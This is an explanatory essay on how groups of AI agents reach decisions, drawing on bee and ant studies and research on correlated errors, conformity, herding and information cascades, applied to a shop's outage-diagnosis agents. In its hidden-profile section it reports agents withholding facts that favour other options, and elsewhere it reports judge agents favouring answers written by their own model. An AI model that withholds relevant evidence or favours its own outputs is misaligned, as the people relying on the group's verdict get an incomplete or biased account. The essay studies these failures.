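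d = qⱼ × e^T

where qⱼ is the site's true quality and T is her own random error, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With probability μ, however, she skips the inspection and dances for a time unrelated to the site's quality. So λ measures how much bees depend on each other for where to look, and μ measures how often they copy a conclusion.

List and colleagues gave 200 scouts a choice of five sites with qualities 3, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and ran each setting 250 times. A site won if more than a fifth of the scouts were dancing and it had more than twice as many dancers as the runner-up. The table shows how often the best site won when every bee inspected for herself (μ = 0).

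| Weight on dances, λ | Accurate scouts (σ = 0.2) | Inaccurate scouts (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 246 of 250 | 199 of 250 |
| 0.5 | 104 of 250 | 94 of 250 |
| 0.2 | 11 of 250 | 7 of 250 |

In nearly all the other runs, no site won. Scouts with σ = 1 commonly misjudge a site by a factor of 2.7, yet with strong communication they found the best site in four runs out of five. In this model, swarms do much better with inaccurate scouts that share leads than with accurate scouts that rarely communicate.

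The researchers then removed dance-following and inspection in turn. With λ = 0, the bees inspected sites carefully but ignored dances, and no clear winner emerged. With λ = 0.8 and μ = 1, they followed dances without inspecting sites, and quickly reached a consensus on whichever site happened to gain early support. In the run that the paper illustrates, this was the second worst of the five. Pure following (λ = 1) also failed, because no bee discovered a site that others weren't already advertising. These results come from a model, but they fit field experiments in which swarms usually chose the best site.

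A recruited AI agent should inspect the evidence itself instead of repeating the endorsement. The message "Check the database's connection record from just before the first failed purchase" tells the agent where to look, as a bee's dance does, while "Three of us think it's the database" could lead it to add a fourth vote without checking. A designer can enforce this rule by counting an endorsement only if the agent's action log shows that it opened the record.

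The comparison between bees and agents is imperfect because the simulation draws each bee's error T independently, whereas two agents built on the same model may misread the same record in the same way. Having each agent inspect the record itself prevents copying, but doesn't remove any correlation already present in their errors.

### How alike AI agents err

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model came online at the same time to write a game together. Eighteen of them gave their branch, a separate line of work on the code, the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. These choices have no right answer, so they show similarity rather than shared error. Another Anthropic experiment, in which each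 agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, comes closer to showing shared error. Over half the agents built one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to each other.

*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) measured the correlation directly by asking seven open models, ten times per question, whether a proposed answer matched the correct one. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgements by one model correlated at between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten of them were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements. The example of ten agents with r = 0.5 is therefore at the favourable end of this range.

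Those models were small, but larger ones also repeat themselves. Chen found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from the best model in a pool of 15, most of them strong models of mid-2026. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) drew 50 answers per question. In one set of results on graduate-level science questions, a model's agreement with itself was at least 80 percent in 77 percent of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases.

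Using different models makes the judgements more independent. Six models of similar accuracy in Chen's pool had an average correlation of 0.42, about half that of one model with itself. Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. On a mix of easier benchmarks, the correlation was 0.53 between models from the same developer and 0.46 between models from different ones. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

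Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth 2.18 independent votes, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. The panel was right on 72.0 percent of 1,000 items and its best member on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

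Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and many of the items are ambiguous, so some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. Across three datasets, ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, although Kohli had to estimate this from pooled answers because the data did not track individuals.

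Using more accurate models may not make their judgements more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they agree more often if they are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

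The form of the question also matters. When Chen gave 79 science questions to a large pool of models as multiple choice, every question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the 79. The shop's agents choose from three listed causes, but the engineers who made the list had to answer an open-ended question. If they left out the true cause, the agents cannot select it by voting.

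To measure r, a designer needs cases with known answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models sorting software packages were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. That estimate is based on how often the models gave the same answer, so agreement on correct answers also lowered it.

A lower correlation is also no guarantee of fewer shared mistakes. If two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and these errors have correlation r, both accept it with probability

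p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. Replacing one with a less similar model, so that the correlation between their mistakes (r) falls from 0.36 to 0.26, cuts their shared mistakes from 9.8 to 8.2 percent of false claims. But if the new model accepts 25 percent of false claims, the shared mistakes fall only to 9.5 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found much the same with 15 open models, whose verdicts they read from the models' internal activity. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, against 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but shared only slightly fewer mistakes, 8.9 percent against 9.8 percent. With a second method of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families shared more mistakes than pairs from the same family, 8.9 percent against 8.4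 percent.

### When each agent holds a different part of the evidence

Agents that investigate separately may find different facts, and a vote alone can't combine them. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1985 with tasks called hidden profiles. In these tasks, the facts that every member knows favour a wrong option, but the group can identify the right one by pooling what each member alone knows.

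Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks. In one, four agents choose among North Hill, East Town and West City. All four know that the two towns have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to the hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. One knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which has a driveway as well as the trails.

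On three tasks of this kind, GPT-4.1 agents were right 0.8 percent of the time before discussion and 23.3 percent after it. When they had all the facts from the start, they were right 73.3 percent of the time. Human groups improved from 12.5 to 38.5 percent with discussion, and scored 60.4 percent when they had all the facts. Across the 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1 percent, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7 percent. Larger groups did worse. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once somebody had stated it, but that they failed to ask what the others knew.

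Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models. Groups of four agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investment or buying property, then voted. A group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Each model took part in 400 episodes. Groups of Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, succeeded about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other models succeeded between 17 and 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance, because the shared facts pulled them towards the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts succeeded close to 100 percent of the time.

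Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models do better on this test. Li and colleagues tested models from four other families and found that neither size nor individual reasoning reliably predicted how well a group did. Either way, a designer can't infer a group's performance from how well one agent does alone, because nearly every agent in Anthropic's test could solve the task when given all the facts.

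Independent judgements are of limited use in hidden profiles, where the agents have seen mostly the same misleading facts before any discussion. Each agent's chance of being right is then far below one half, and Condorcet's theorem implies that adding more voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The agents need to share what they have observed while still reaching their own verdicts.

Agents left to themselves don't share facts evenly. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* that models trained to reason before answering tended to disclose facts that supported their own choice and withhold facts that supported other choices. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model that wasn't trained to reason this way, disclosed more of the decisive facts. It used them less well, but its groups still gained more from discussion.

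### What the remedies cost and gain

The easiest protection is to hide each agent's first answer from the others until all have answered. This adds no time if the agents work in parallel, whereas ten agents answering in turn take ten times as long. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a GPT and a Claude model took turns debating moral dilemmas. Nearly 90 percent of the debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, but only 40 percent when GPT did. The dilemmas had no agreed answer, so the result shows that speaking order affects consensus, but not that it reduces accuracy. The failure-diagnosis experiments by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are better evidence on accuracy, because agents that read each other's assessments before voting often settled on the same wrong part.

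Sealed answers also record how many agents favour each option before discussion can influence them. According to *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), agreement after a debate provides less independent corroboration than the number of agents suggests. If six agents named the database before talking and ten did afterwards, six is the better measure of its independent support.

The designer can deal with hidden profiles by having each agent list what it found, including facts that count against its own view, before anyone argues for a cause. The list takes one more round and uses some of the agents' context windows. Li and colleagues report that a simple structured communication protocol improved results substantially across model families. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, add a controller that selects at each turn what the group needs. If the group needs new evidence, the controller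 prompts the agent that has spoken least, assuming it has the most left to share. Across 12 models, this method gave more accurate decisions than fixed turns or free discussion, and sometimes did better than giving every agent all the evidence. However, this method is slow because the controller may try out several possible requests before choosing one.

The list should quote the logs, since a mistake in a shared summary reaches every reader. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026), 600 people in groups of four estimated a temperature over 25 rounds while seeing each other's estimates. In some groups, the researchers distorted an estimate before storing it, so several members could see the same wrong number. In others, they distorted each reader's copy separately. Groups with the shared distortion spent more rounds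 clustered around a wrong value. GPT agents did not show the same weakness, so the main reason to quote in AI groups is that it takes little effort.

Mixing models is worthwhile only if they are about equally good. In Chen's tests, a vote among three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average. On a set of mathematics problems, the advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. Across all 455 possible trios from the pool of 15 models, the majority vote scored on average 10 points below the trio's best model on the harder benchmark, because the weaker models outvoted the strong one.

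Agents can also start from different evidence, as the trees in a random forest do. Giving each of the shop's agents a different log to read should make their errors less alike, though none of the experiments above measured by how much. By Kohli's arithmetic, halving the correlation among the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their worth from 2.2 votes to 3.5, which gives an idea of the possible gain. Dividing the evidence also creates a hidden profile, so it makes sense only if the agents then list what they found.

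| Remedy | Cost in time | Gain in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed first answers | None if agents work in parallel | Less influence from speaking order; better failure diagnosis than voting after reading others' views |
| Evidence listed before discussion | One more round; several with a controller | Substantial for Li and colleagues; better than free discussion across 12 models for Babu and colleagues |
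| Different models | The wait for the slowest model | 2.7 points for Chen when accuracy was similar; a loss when it was not |
| Different evidence | None if the search divides, plus the round for listing | Not measured separately |

For the shop, this suggests sending the agents to different logs, collecting sealed verdicts, sharing the log entries they found, and then taking a second sealed vote. The extra minute costs $100 and a wrong repair costs $2,000, so the second vote saves money on average if it lowers the chance of a wrong repair by more than five percentage points.

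## Sharing opinions without locking in an early mistake

Sealed verdicts keep agents independent at the start, but the agents eventually have to read each other's findings. Supporters of one answer can then begin to recruit others. Recruitment speeds up the group's decision, but it can also spread an early mistake, since each new supporter makes the next one easier to win. In the shop's outage, the early mistake would probably be to blame the release, which is the quickest cause to check.

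### How a scent trail holds ants to poorer food

A black garden ant (*Lasius niger*) that finds sugar recruits others by laying marks of pheromone, a chemical signal, on the ground as she walks home. Other ants follow the marks to the food and add their own. *Mass Recruitement* (1987) describes an experiment in which colonies already recruiting to a weak sugar solution were then offered one ten times as concentrated. *Lasius niger* and the Argentine ant, which both rely on trails, failed to shift their foraging to the richer source. Two other species, which combine trails with group recruitment, adjusted rapidly.

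The trail-laying ants do respond to the quality of food. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1993), in *Modulation of trail laying in the ant Lasius niger*, found that foragers on the stronger solution laid 43 percent more marks than foragers on the weaker one. The marks also fade fairly quickly, with an average lifetime of about 47 minutes. The colony stays where it is because of how ants choose between trails. Biologists usually write the share of ants that take trail A as

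(k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

where A and B are the amounts of scent on the two trails, k is the attraction of an unmarked path, and n is how sharply ants respond to a difference in scent.

Suppose k = 6, n = 2, and the colony has enough foragers to keep 100 marks on the trail to the poorer food if they all use it, or 143 on the trail to the richer food. If the richer food appears when all the ants are using the poorer trail, the new trail has no marks, so only 6²/(106² + 6²), or 0.3 percent, of the ants take it. Their heavier marking raises the share to 0.4 percent, where it settles. With n = 1, the same colony would start with 5 percent of its ants on the new trail and end with 88 percent. The colony stays on the poorer trail when n = 2 because the squared response turns a lead in scent into a much larger lead in traffic.

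Faster fading would also let the colony switch to the richer source. If the marks lasted a fifth as long, the same traffic would sustain only 20 of them on the poorer trail, and even with n = 2, 96 percent of the foragers would end up at the richer source. How long trails last varies among real species. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, short-lived trails suit food that comes and goes, while long-lived trails suit food that lasts. Crowding can have a similar effect to fading. Grüter and colleagues (2012) found in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* that *Lasius niger* colonies stayed flexible when crowding at a popular feeder held back further recruitment to it.

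A honeybee's dances for a site fade regardless of what other bees do, so the site keeps its support only if new scouts approve of it. *Lasius niger* foragers also mark less as a bout of recruitment goes on, so fading support can't be the whole difference between the two insects. How the insects respond to recruiters probably matters too. In the swarm model of List and colleagues, scouts follow dances for each site in proportion to their number (n = 1), so a good cavity found late can still overtake a mediocre one.

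Recruitment can also be too weak, since a group that barely responds to its recruiters may never concentrate on any one option. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a general model of such groups to show that the chance of picking the best option is highest at an intermediate strength of feedback. The best strength depends on the number of options, so a procedure tuned on outages with two candidate causes may work badly on outages with six.

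### When a wrong majority sustains itself

Physicists have a formula for how neighbouring atoms in a magnet come to point the same way, and several researchers now apply it to AI agents. Let m be the net majority, which is the share of agents with the right answer minus the share with the wrong one. It runs from −1 to +1, and eight right agents out of ten give m = 0.6. If every agent sees all the others and they revise together, the net majority in the next round is, on average,

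m(t + 1) = tanh(b(Jm(t) + h))

Here J is conformity, h is the pull of the evidence towards the right answer, and 1/b is the amount of noise in the agents' replies. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between −1 and +1. Under this rule, a single agent's odds of answering correctly are e^(2b(Jm + h)) to 1.

Suppose first that the evidence favours neither side, so h = 0. When the majority m is small, tanh barely changes the number it acts on, so each round multiplies m by about bJ. If bJ is below 1, m shrinks towards zero. If bJ is 1.5, an m of 0.1 grows to 0.15, then 0.22, and levels off at 0.86, with 93 percent of the agents on the side that happened to lead at the start.

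Evidence can break this hold, but only if it is strong enough. Keep bJ at 1.5 and let nine agents in ten start with the wrong answer, so m = −0.8. If bh is 0.1, the next round gives

tanh(1.5 × (−0.8) + 0.1) = tanh(−1.1) = −0.80

and the group stays where it is. If bh is 0.3, the next round gives tanh(−0.9) = −0.72, and the wrong majority keeps shrinking. The right answer takes the lead in the ninth round and ends with 97 percent of the agents.

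The limit between these cases is the pull at which the S-shaped curve just touches the line m(t + 1) = m(t). At that point the slope of the curve is 1, which means that m = −√(1 − 1/bJ). Putting this back into the rule gives

limit on bh = bJ√(1 − 1/bJ) − artanh √(1 − 1/bJ)

where artanh reverses tanh. For bJ = 1.5, the limit is 0.866 − 0.658, or about 0.21. The table also expresses the limit as an accuracy, namely how often an agent would be right if the others were evenly split.

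| Conformity bJ | Largest pull bh that a wrong majority survives | Agent's accuracy at that pull when the others are evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.21 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.53 | 74% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 93% |

At high conformity, a group can stay wrong even though nearly every member would find the right answer without a majority against it. This happens only if a large enough majority starts out wrong. With bJ = 1.5 and bh = 0.1, that majority must be more than about 60 percent of the group. If fewer members start out wrong, about 95 percent of the group ends up right.

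Ten agents won't follow the rule exactly. Chance swings in a group of N agents are roughly 1/√N, or about 0.3 for ten agents, which is enough to push the group into a trap or out of one. Most debates also stop after two or three rounds, when the group with bh = 0.3 would still be wrong, although it would have recovered by the ninth round.

Adding noise weakens conformity, but it also weakens the influence of the evidence, because b multiplies both. Suppose J is 1.5 and h is 0.1. A wrong majority can survive when b is 1. Lowering b to 0.6 prevents this by reducing bJ to 0.9, but the group then settles with only 69 percent of its agents on the right answer. The shop's rule of eight in ten would rarely produce a decision at that level.

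### How strongly AI agents follow a majority

*AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) measured conformity among agents that had no reason to prefer either of two opinions. Each agent started with one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers then picked one agent at a time, showed it every other agent's current opinion and asked which opinion it supported. The replies followed the tanh curve in every model tested except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

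In groups of 50, agents built on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents built on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents generally followed the majority less strongly as groups grew, so most models had a group size above which full agreement became very unlikely. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. A team of ten is well below all three limits, so its members could easily come to agree on an answer that none of them had a reason for.

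In a follow-up study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing views, on topics ranging from immigration policy to cats and dogs. They measured each model's conformity and its leaning on each pair, then used the limit above to predict where a majority against that leaning could survive. They predicted that it could on about 60 percent of the pairs for a Gemini model and about 30 percent for a ChatGPT model. To check the prediction, they started groups with 95 percent of the agents on the side that the model disfavoured. The groups mostly stayed on that side for pairs where the majority was predicted to be able to survive, and mostly returned to their usual view for the rest.

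Some groups kept an opinion after the pressure that produced it was gone. On one pair of views about gender, the researchers started with a group of 50 agents and added 35 stubborn ones that never changed their opinion. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents changed another group's opinion only while they were present. None of the agents remembered earlier rounds, so the current list of opinions alone was enough to preserve the effect in the first group.

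These agents saw a list of opinions without any reasons, and most of the pairs have no right answer. The same is true of some of the debates in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026), but the paper also includes two more practical tasks. In one, a group of GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios. In the other, six copies of a model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, with human verdicts as the standard. The portfolio agents started with a mild bias towards American shares, and the judges started with a mild bias towards answers that their own model had written.

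Okawa varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. At a temperature of 0.1, the groups reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds, so a rule that stopped the debate as soon as the agents agreed would have locked in that bias. At 0.8 and 1.4, the groups resisted their initial biases better. Temperatures below 0.5 also lowered portfolio returns and agreement with the human judges.

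Mixing models weakened the effect. Okawa had groups of three agents choose between two symbols and varied how strongly the agents leaned towards one. Groups of identical agents ended with net majorities between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek ended between −0.5 and 0.2. Agents with different leanings tip at different points, so the group responds less abruptly. In the two practical tasks, giving the agents different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance.

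Raising the temperature does not reliably solve the problem. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues found no significant difference in majority-following between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5. This may be compatible with Okawa's result, since Okawa's groups became robust only above 0.5, but a designer would have to test the setting on their own model and task.

### Larger groups are more predictable, but not more often right

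*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that meet in pairs and never see the whole group. In each meeting, both agents choose one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't, and each remembers its last five meetings. The researchers extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, which let them simulate groups of thousands of agents.

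In small groups, early luck could lead the agents to agree on either word. As the groups grew, one word won more reliably. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the same word won 59.9 percent of the time in groups of three, 72.0 percent in groups of 10, 98.1 percent in groups of 100, and every time in groups of 1,000. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

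The winning word wasn't always the one agents preferred at the start. Some groups amplified their agents' initial preference, some reversed it, and some developed a preference when individual agents had none. When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents built on any of the four models started with almost the same preference, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT and Llama agents on "his". If a large group gives the same answer every time it is rerun, that answer may therefore reflect the model more than the question.

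*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) tested groups on questions with right answers. In each group, 32 copies of a small Llama model judged claims about the climate over several rounds. Fukushima first queried single agents 31,824 times to measure how the messages an agent reads affect its verdict. From these measurements, Fukushima predicted that a wrong consensus would become impossible if agents read messages from fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents on average.

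The prediction failed. In 1,414 group runs, the right side won less than half the time from every starting split, and only 28 to 45 percent of the time when three-quarters of the agents began with the right answer. The wording of a claim biased agents towards one verdict before they read any messages, and the claims in the group runs biased them further towards the wrong verdict than the calibration claims had on average. Fukushima had therefore overestimated h. With the value of h for each claim and the same measured message weights, the formula reproduced the results. Predictions made this way for a second small model matched the outcome in 15 of 16 conditions. Fukushima did not detect the wording bias in a 70-billion-parameter model.

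Agents that read each other's reasons in a debate seem to recover from early mistakes more often, since many teams in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments overturned wrong first-round majorities. The tanh rule treats every supporter of an answer alike, so it doesn't account for an agent who posts a decisive log entry. The rule probably describes the risk of locking in a mistake best when agents see only tallies or short verdicts.

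### Answering in turn and the Music Lab

Agents that answer one after another can lock in an error even when each reasons perfectly. Suppose each of the shop's agents has private evidence that is right 60 percent of the time, sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and relies on its own evidence in a tie. If the first two agents blame the release, the third should blame it too, even if its own evidence points to the database, because the two verdicts together outweigh that evidence. Its verdict then adds no information, and neither does any later one. Economists call this an information cascade.

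The cascade begins as soon as one answer leads by two, so for agents of this accuracy it is wrong 30.8 percent of the time, as often as a vote that stops at a lead of two. A hundred agents answering in turn would do no better than the first four or so. If 101 agents voted independently, the majority would be wrong only 2 percent of the time.

Language models may be slower to join a cascade than this calculation assumes. *Steering the Herd* (2025) reports that models gave too much weight to new evidence against their current belief and too little to evidence for it, so a cascade needed a stronger public belief to take hold. If agents joined only at a lead of 3, the error rate would fall to 22.9 percent, but a large group would still be only about as accurate as a small one.

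The best-known experiment on this kind of feedback is the Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They let people choose among 48 unfamiliar songs in several separate online "worlds". People in some worlds could see how often others had downloaded each song. Visible counts made the hits bigger and also harder to predict, because different songs became popular in different worlds.

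Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 168,480 agents built on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs and gave the agents titles and lyrics instead of audio. Each agent read the list of titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents did this without seeing how often others had recommended each song, which gave a measure of each song's appeal. Each model also had sixteen worlds of 720 agents who saw the current recommendation counts. In eight of these worlds the titles were in random order, and in the other eight the most recommended songs came first.

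The researchers measured herding by how far the songs' shares of recommendations moved away from their shares in the independent world. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is song i's share when agents can see the counts and qᵢ is its share when they can't. On average, the agents' divergence was about nine times the human figure with titles in random order and four times with popular songs first. These ratios overstate the difference in a way, because D grows roughly with the square of the shift. If two songs deserve equal shares, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives 0.19. Nine times the divergence therefore means a shift about three times as large.

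Early choices had a lasting effect. When popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal did, for all 13 models. When titles were in random order, this was true of 12 models but not of people.

Hashemi and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each world to see whether the groups corrected themselves. Among people, popularity moved closer to appeal in 15 of 16 worlds. With titles in random order, for example, the rank correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and its average change was close to zero when popular songs were listed first. The agents might have corrected themselves in a longer run, but 720 choices is far more than most teams of agents will make.

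Stronger models herded less. With popular songs first, a model's score on a general intelligence index correlated at −0.85 with its divergence. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found seemingly the opposite, that stronger models follow majorities more closely, but on a different task. Their agents had only each other's opinions to go on, so joining the majority was a sensible way to reach agreement, while agents in the song experiment could read the lyrics. Today's best models may herd even less on simple tasks like judging songs, though Hashemi and colleagues caution that less susceptible models did not always correct themselves.

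The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to the songs, could sample as many as they liked and chose what to download, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. Every population also consisted of copies of one model, although the researchers gave the agents different ages, countries and musical tastes. A song has no correct number of recommendations, so the experiment measures how far the agents departed from independent judgement. Those departures are errors only if the independent judgements were sound.

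### When sharing everything ends the search too soon

In a cascade, the group loses information because agents see verdicts without the evidence. Sharing all the evidence doesn't fully solve the problem, because a group that learns together may also stop exploring together. Gao and Bai (2025), in *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, showed this with simulated hiring committees. In each round, ten managers each hired a candidate from one of ten groups and saw whether the hire succeeded. Some managers learned only from their own hires, while others saw every choice and result in the committee.

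The managers were GPT-4o agents, people, or programs that updated their beliefs exactly according to probability theory. Each program drew a plausible success rate for every group from its current beliefs, then hired from the group with the highest draw. Some candidate groups were better than others in one version of the task, while all ten were equally good in another.

| Managers | Rounds | Gain in total successes from sharing when one group was best | Hiring under sharing when all groups were equal |
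|---|---|---|---|
| Probability-based programs | 1,000 | 2.1% | Over half of hires from a few groups; under 1% from some others |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 4.75% | About 80% of hires from one group |
| People | 50 | 17.0% | One group took over half of final-round hires in 78% of trials |

Sharing helped when one group was best because each of the ten managers learned from ten results per round instead of one. The programs identified the best group about 170 rounds sooner than when they worked alone. When all groups were equal, this faster learning hurt the candidates because a few lucky results made one group look better to every manager at once. The managers then stopped trying the other groups, so nobody collected the results that would have corrected the impression. GPT-4o agents that worked alone hired between 5 and 15 percent of their candidates from each group.

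The bias did not reduce the number of successful hires the probability-based programs made, since all groups were equally good, but it meant that the overlooked candidates were not hired. Whether ending exploration early does harm therefore depends on whose outcomes are considered. *Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a revised version of the study, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern for them.

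Gao and Bai found that the bias shrank but did not disappear when managers explored more or began with optimistic beliefs about every group. The shop's agents could similarly treat a cause that nobody has checked as open instead of unlikely. Hashemi and colleagues found a comparable effect in their song experiment, where herding and unpredictability both fell when each agent could choose 12 songs to read instead of four.

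### What agents see, in what order, and for how long

Before letting a group share opinions, a designer can estimate how easily it would lock in a mistake by testing a single agent. The designer gives the agent old outages with known causes, along with made-up verdicts from the other agents. If those verdicts are evenly split, the natural logarithm of the agent's odds of being right is 2bh. If they are all wrong, it is 2(bh − bJ). Suppose the agent is right 60 percent of the time in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Then bh is 0.20 and bJ is 1.67. At that level of conformity, a wrong majority can survive if bh is anywhere up to 0.31, so this group is at risk. If the agent were still right 20 percent of the time against unanimous opposition, bJ would be below 1 and the group would not lock in. Fukushima's failed prediction is a reason to test several kinds of outage and wordings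 of the question, since h can vary a great deal between them.

If the risk is high, the easiest change is to hide the running totals. In the song experiment, the random-order worlds differed from the independent world only in showing counts, and that was enough to make all 13 models herd. Agents can exchange log entries without learning how many others support each cause. If the interface must list the causes, it should shuffle them for each agent, because listing popular songs first increased herding in 12 of the 13 models.

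Showing each agent the views of fewer others also reduces conformity. In Okawa's debates, biased majorities were weaker in groups with fewer links between agents. But useful evidence also spreads more slowly in such groups. A reasonable compromise for the shop is to send every new log entry to all ten agents but show each agent the verdicts of only two or three others.

Order matters most at the beginning. Sealed first verdicts stop the earliest agents from deciding the outcome, but the shop should also wait until someone has checked all three causes before collecting the verdicts, even if the release notes have been ready for several minutes. The wait is worthwhile only if the checks take much less time than a wrong repair would waste.

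The designer can also keep a few agents out of the discussion. In *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance*, Yang, Galesic and colleagues (2021) modelled groups in which some members evaluate the options and others follow. They found that the group's performance suffers once the share of followers passes a critical level. Two of the shop's ten agents could work only from the logs and add their verdicts at the end. They would still share the errors that come from using the same model as the others, but they couldn't pick up errors from the discussion.

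Endorsements in a written record don't fade unless the designer makes them. One posted in the first minute still counts in the tenth, even if the agent that wrote it would no longer agree. The system can give each endorsement an expiry time and count it again only if the agent reopens the evidence and confirms its view. If expiry times were very short, agents would spend most of their effort repeating checks, and the decision would slow, much as short-lived trails weaken recruitment. If all ten agents renew at the same time, one renewal takes about a minute and costs the shop about $100, so it makes sense to require it once, just before the repair, instead of after every message.

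## Choosing the quorum

The quorum determines when the group stops deliberating and acts. A higher quorum makes the group wait for more judgements, but it also lets a few slow or mistaken members hold up the rest. The shop's rule of eight agents in ten is a quorum, though the choice of eight has so far been arbitrary.

### How ants and bees detect a quorum

The number of ants in a new nest rises over time, so either that number or the elapsed time could trigger a rock ant's switch from leading nestmates to carrying them. Pratt and colleagues ran experiments with a single new nest and changed the number of ants inside it. The ants started carrying once about 9 to 17 nestmates were present, according to Seeley and Visscher, who cite the result in their study of bees.

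Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, found that the ants judge the size of the crowd by how often they bump into nestmates. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* reports that this takes about two minutes. The quorum also depends on what an ant has already done. *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus* reports that ants of this related species require a larger crowd to start carrying at once than to switch to carrying after leading a few tandem runs. An ant that has led others has made several trips to the nest, so she may need less reassurance from the crowd.

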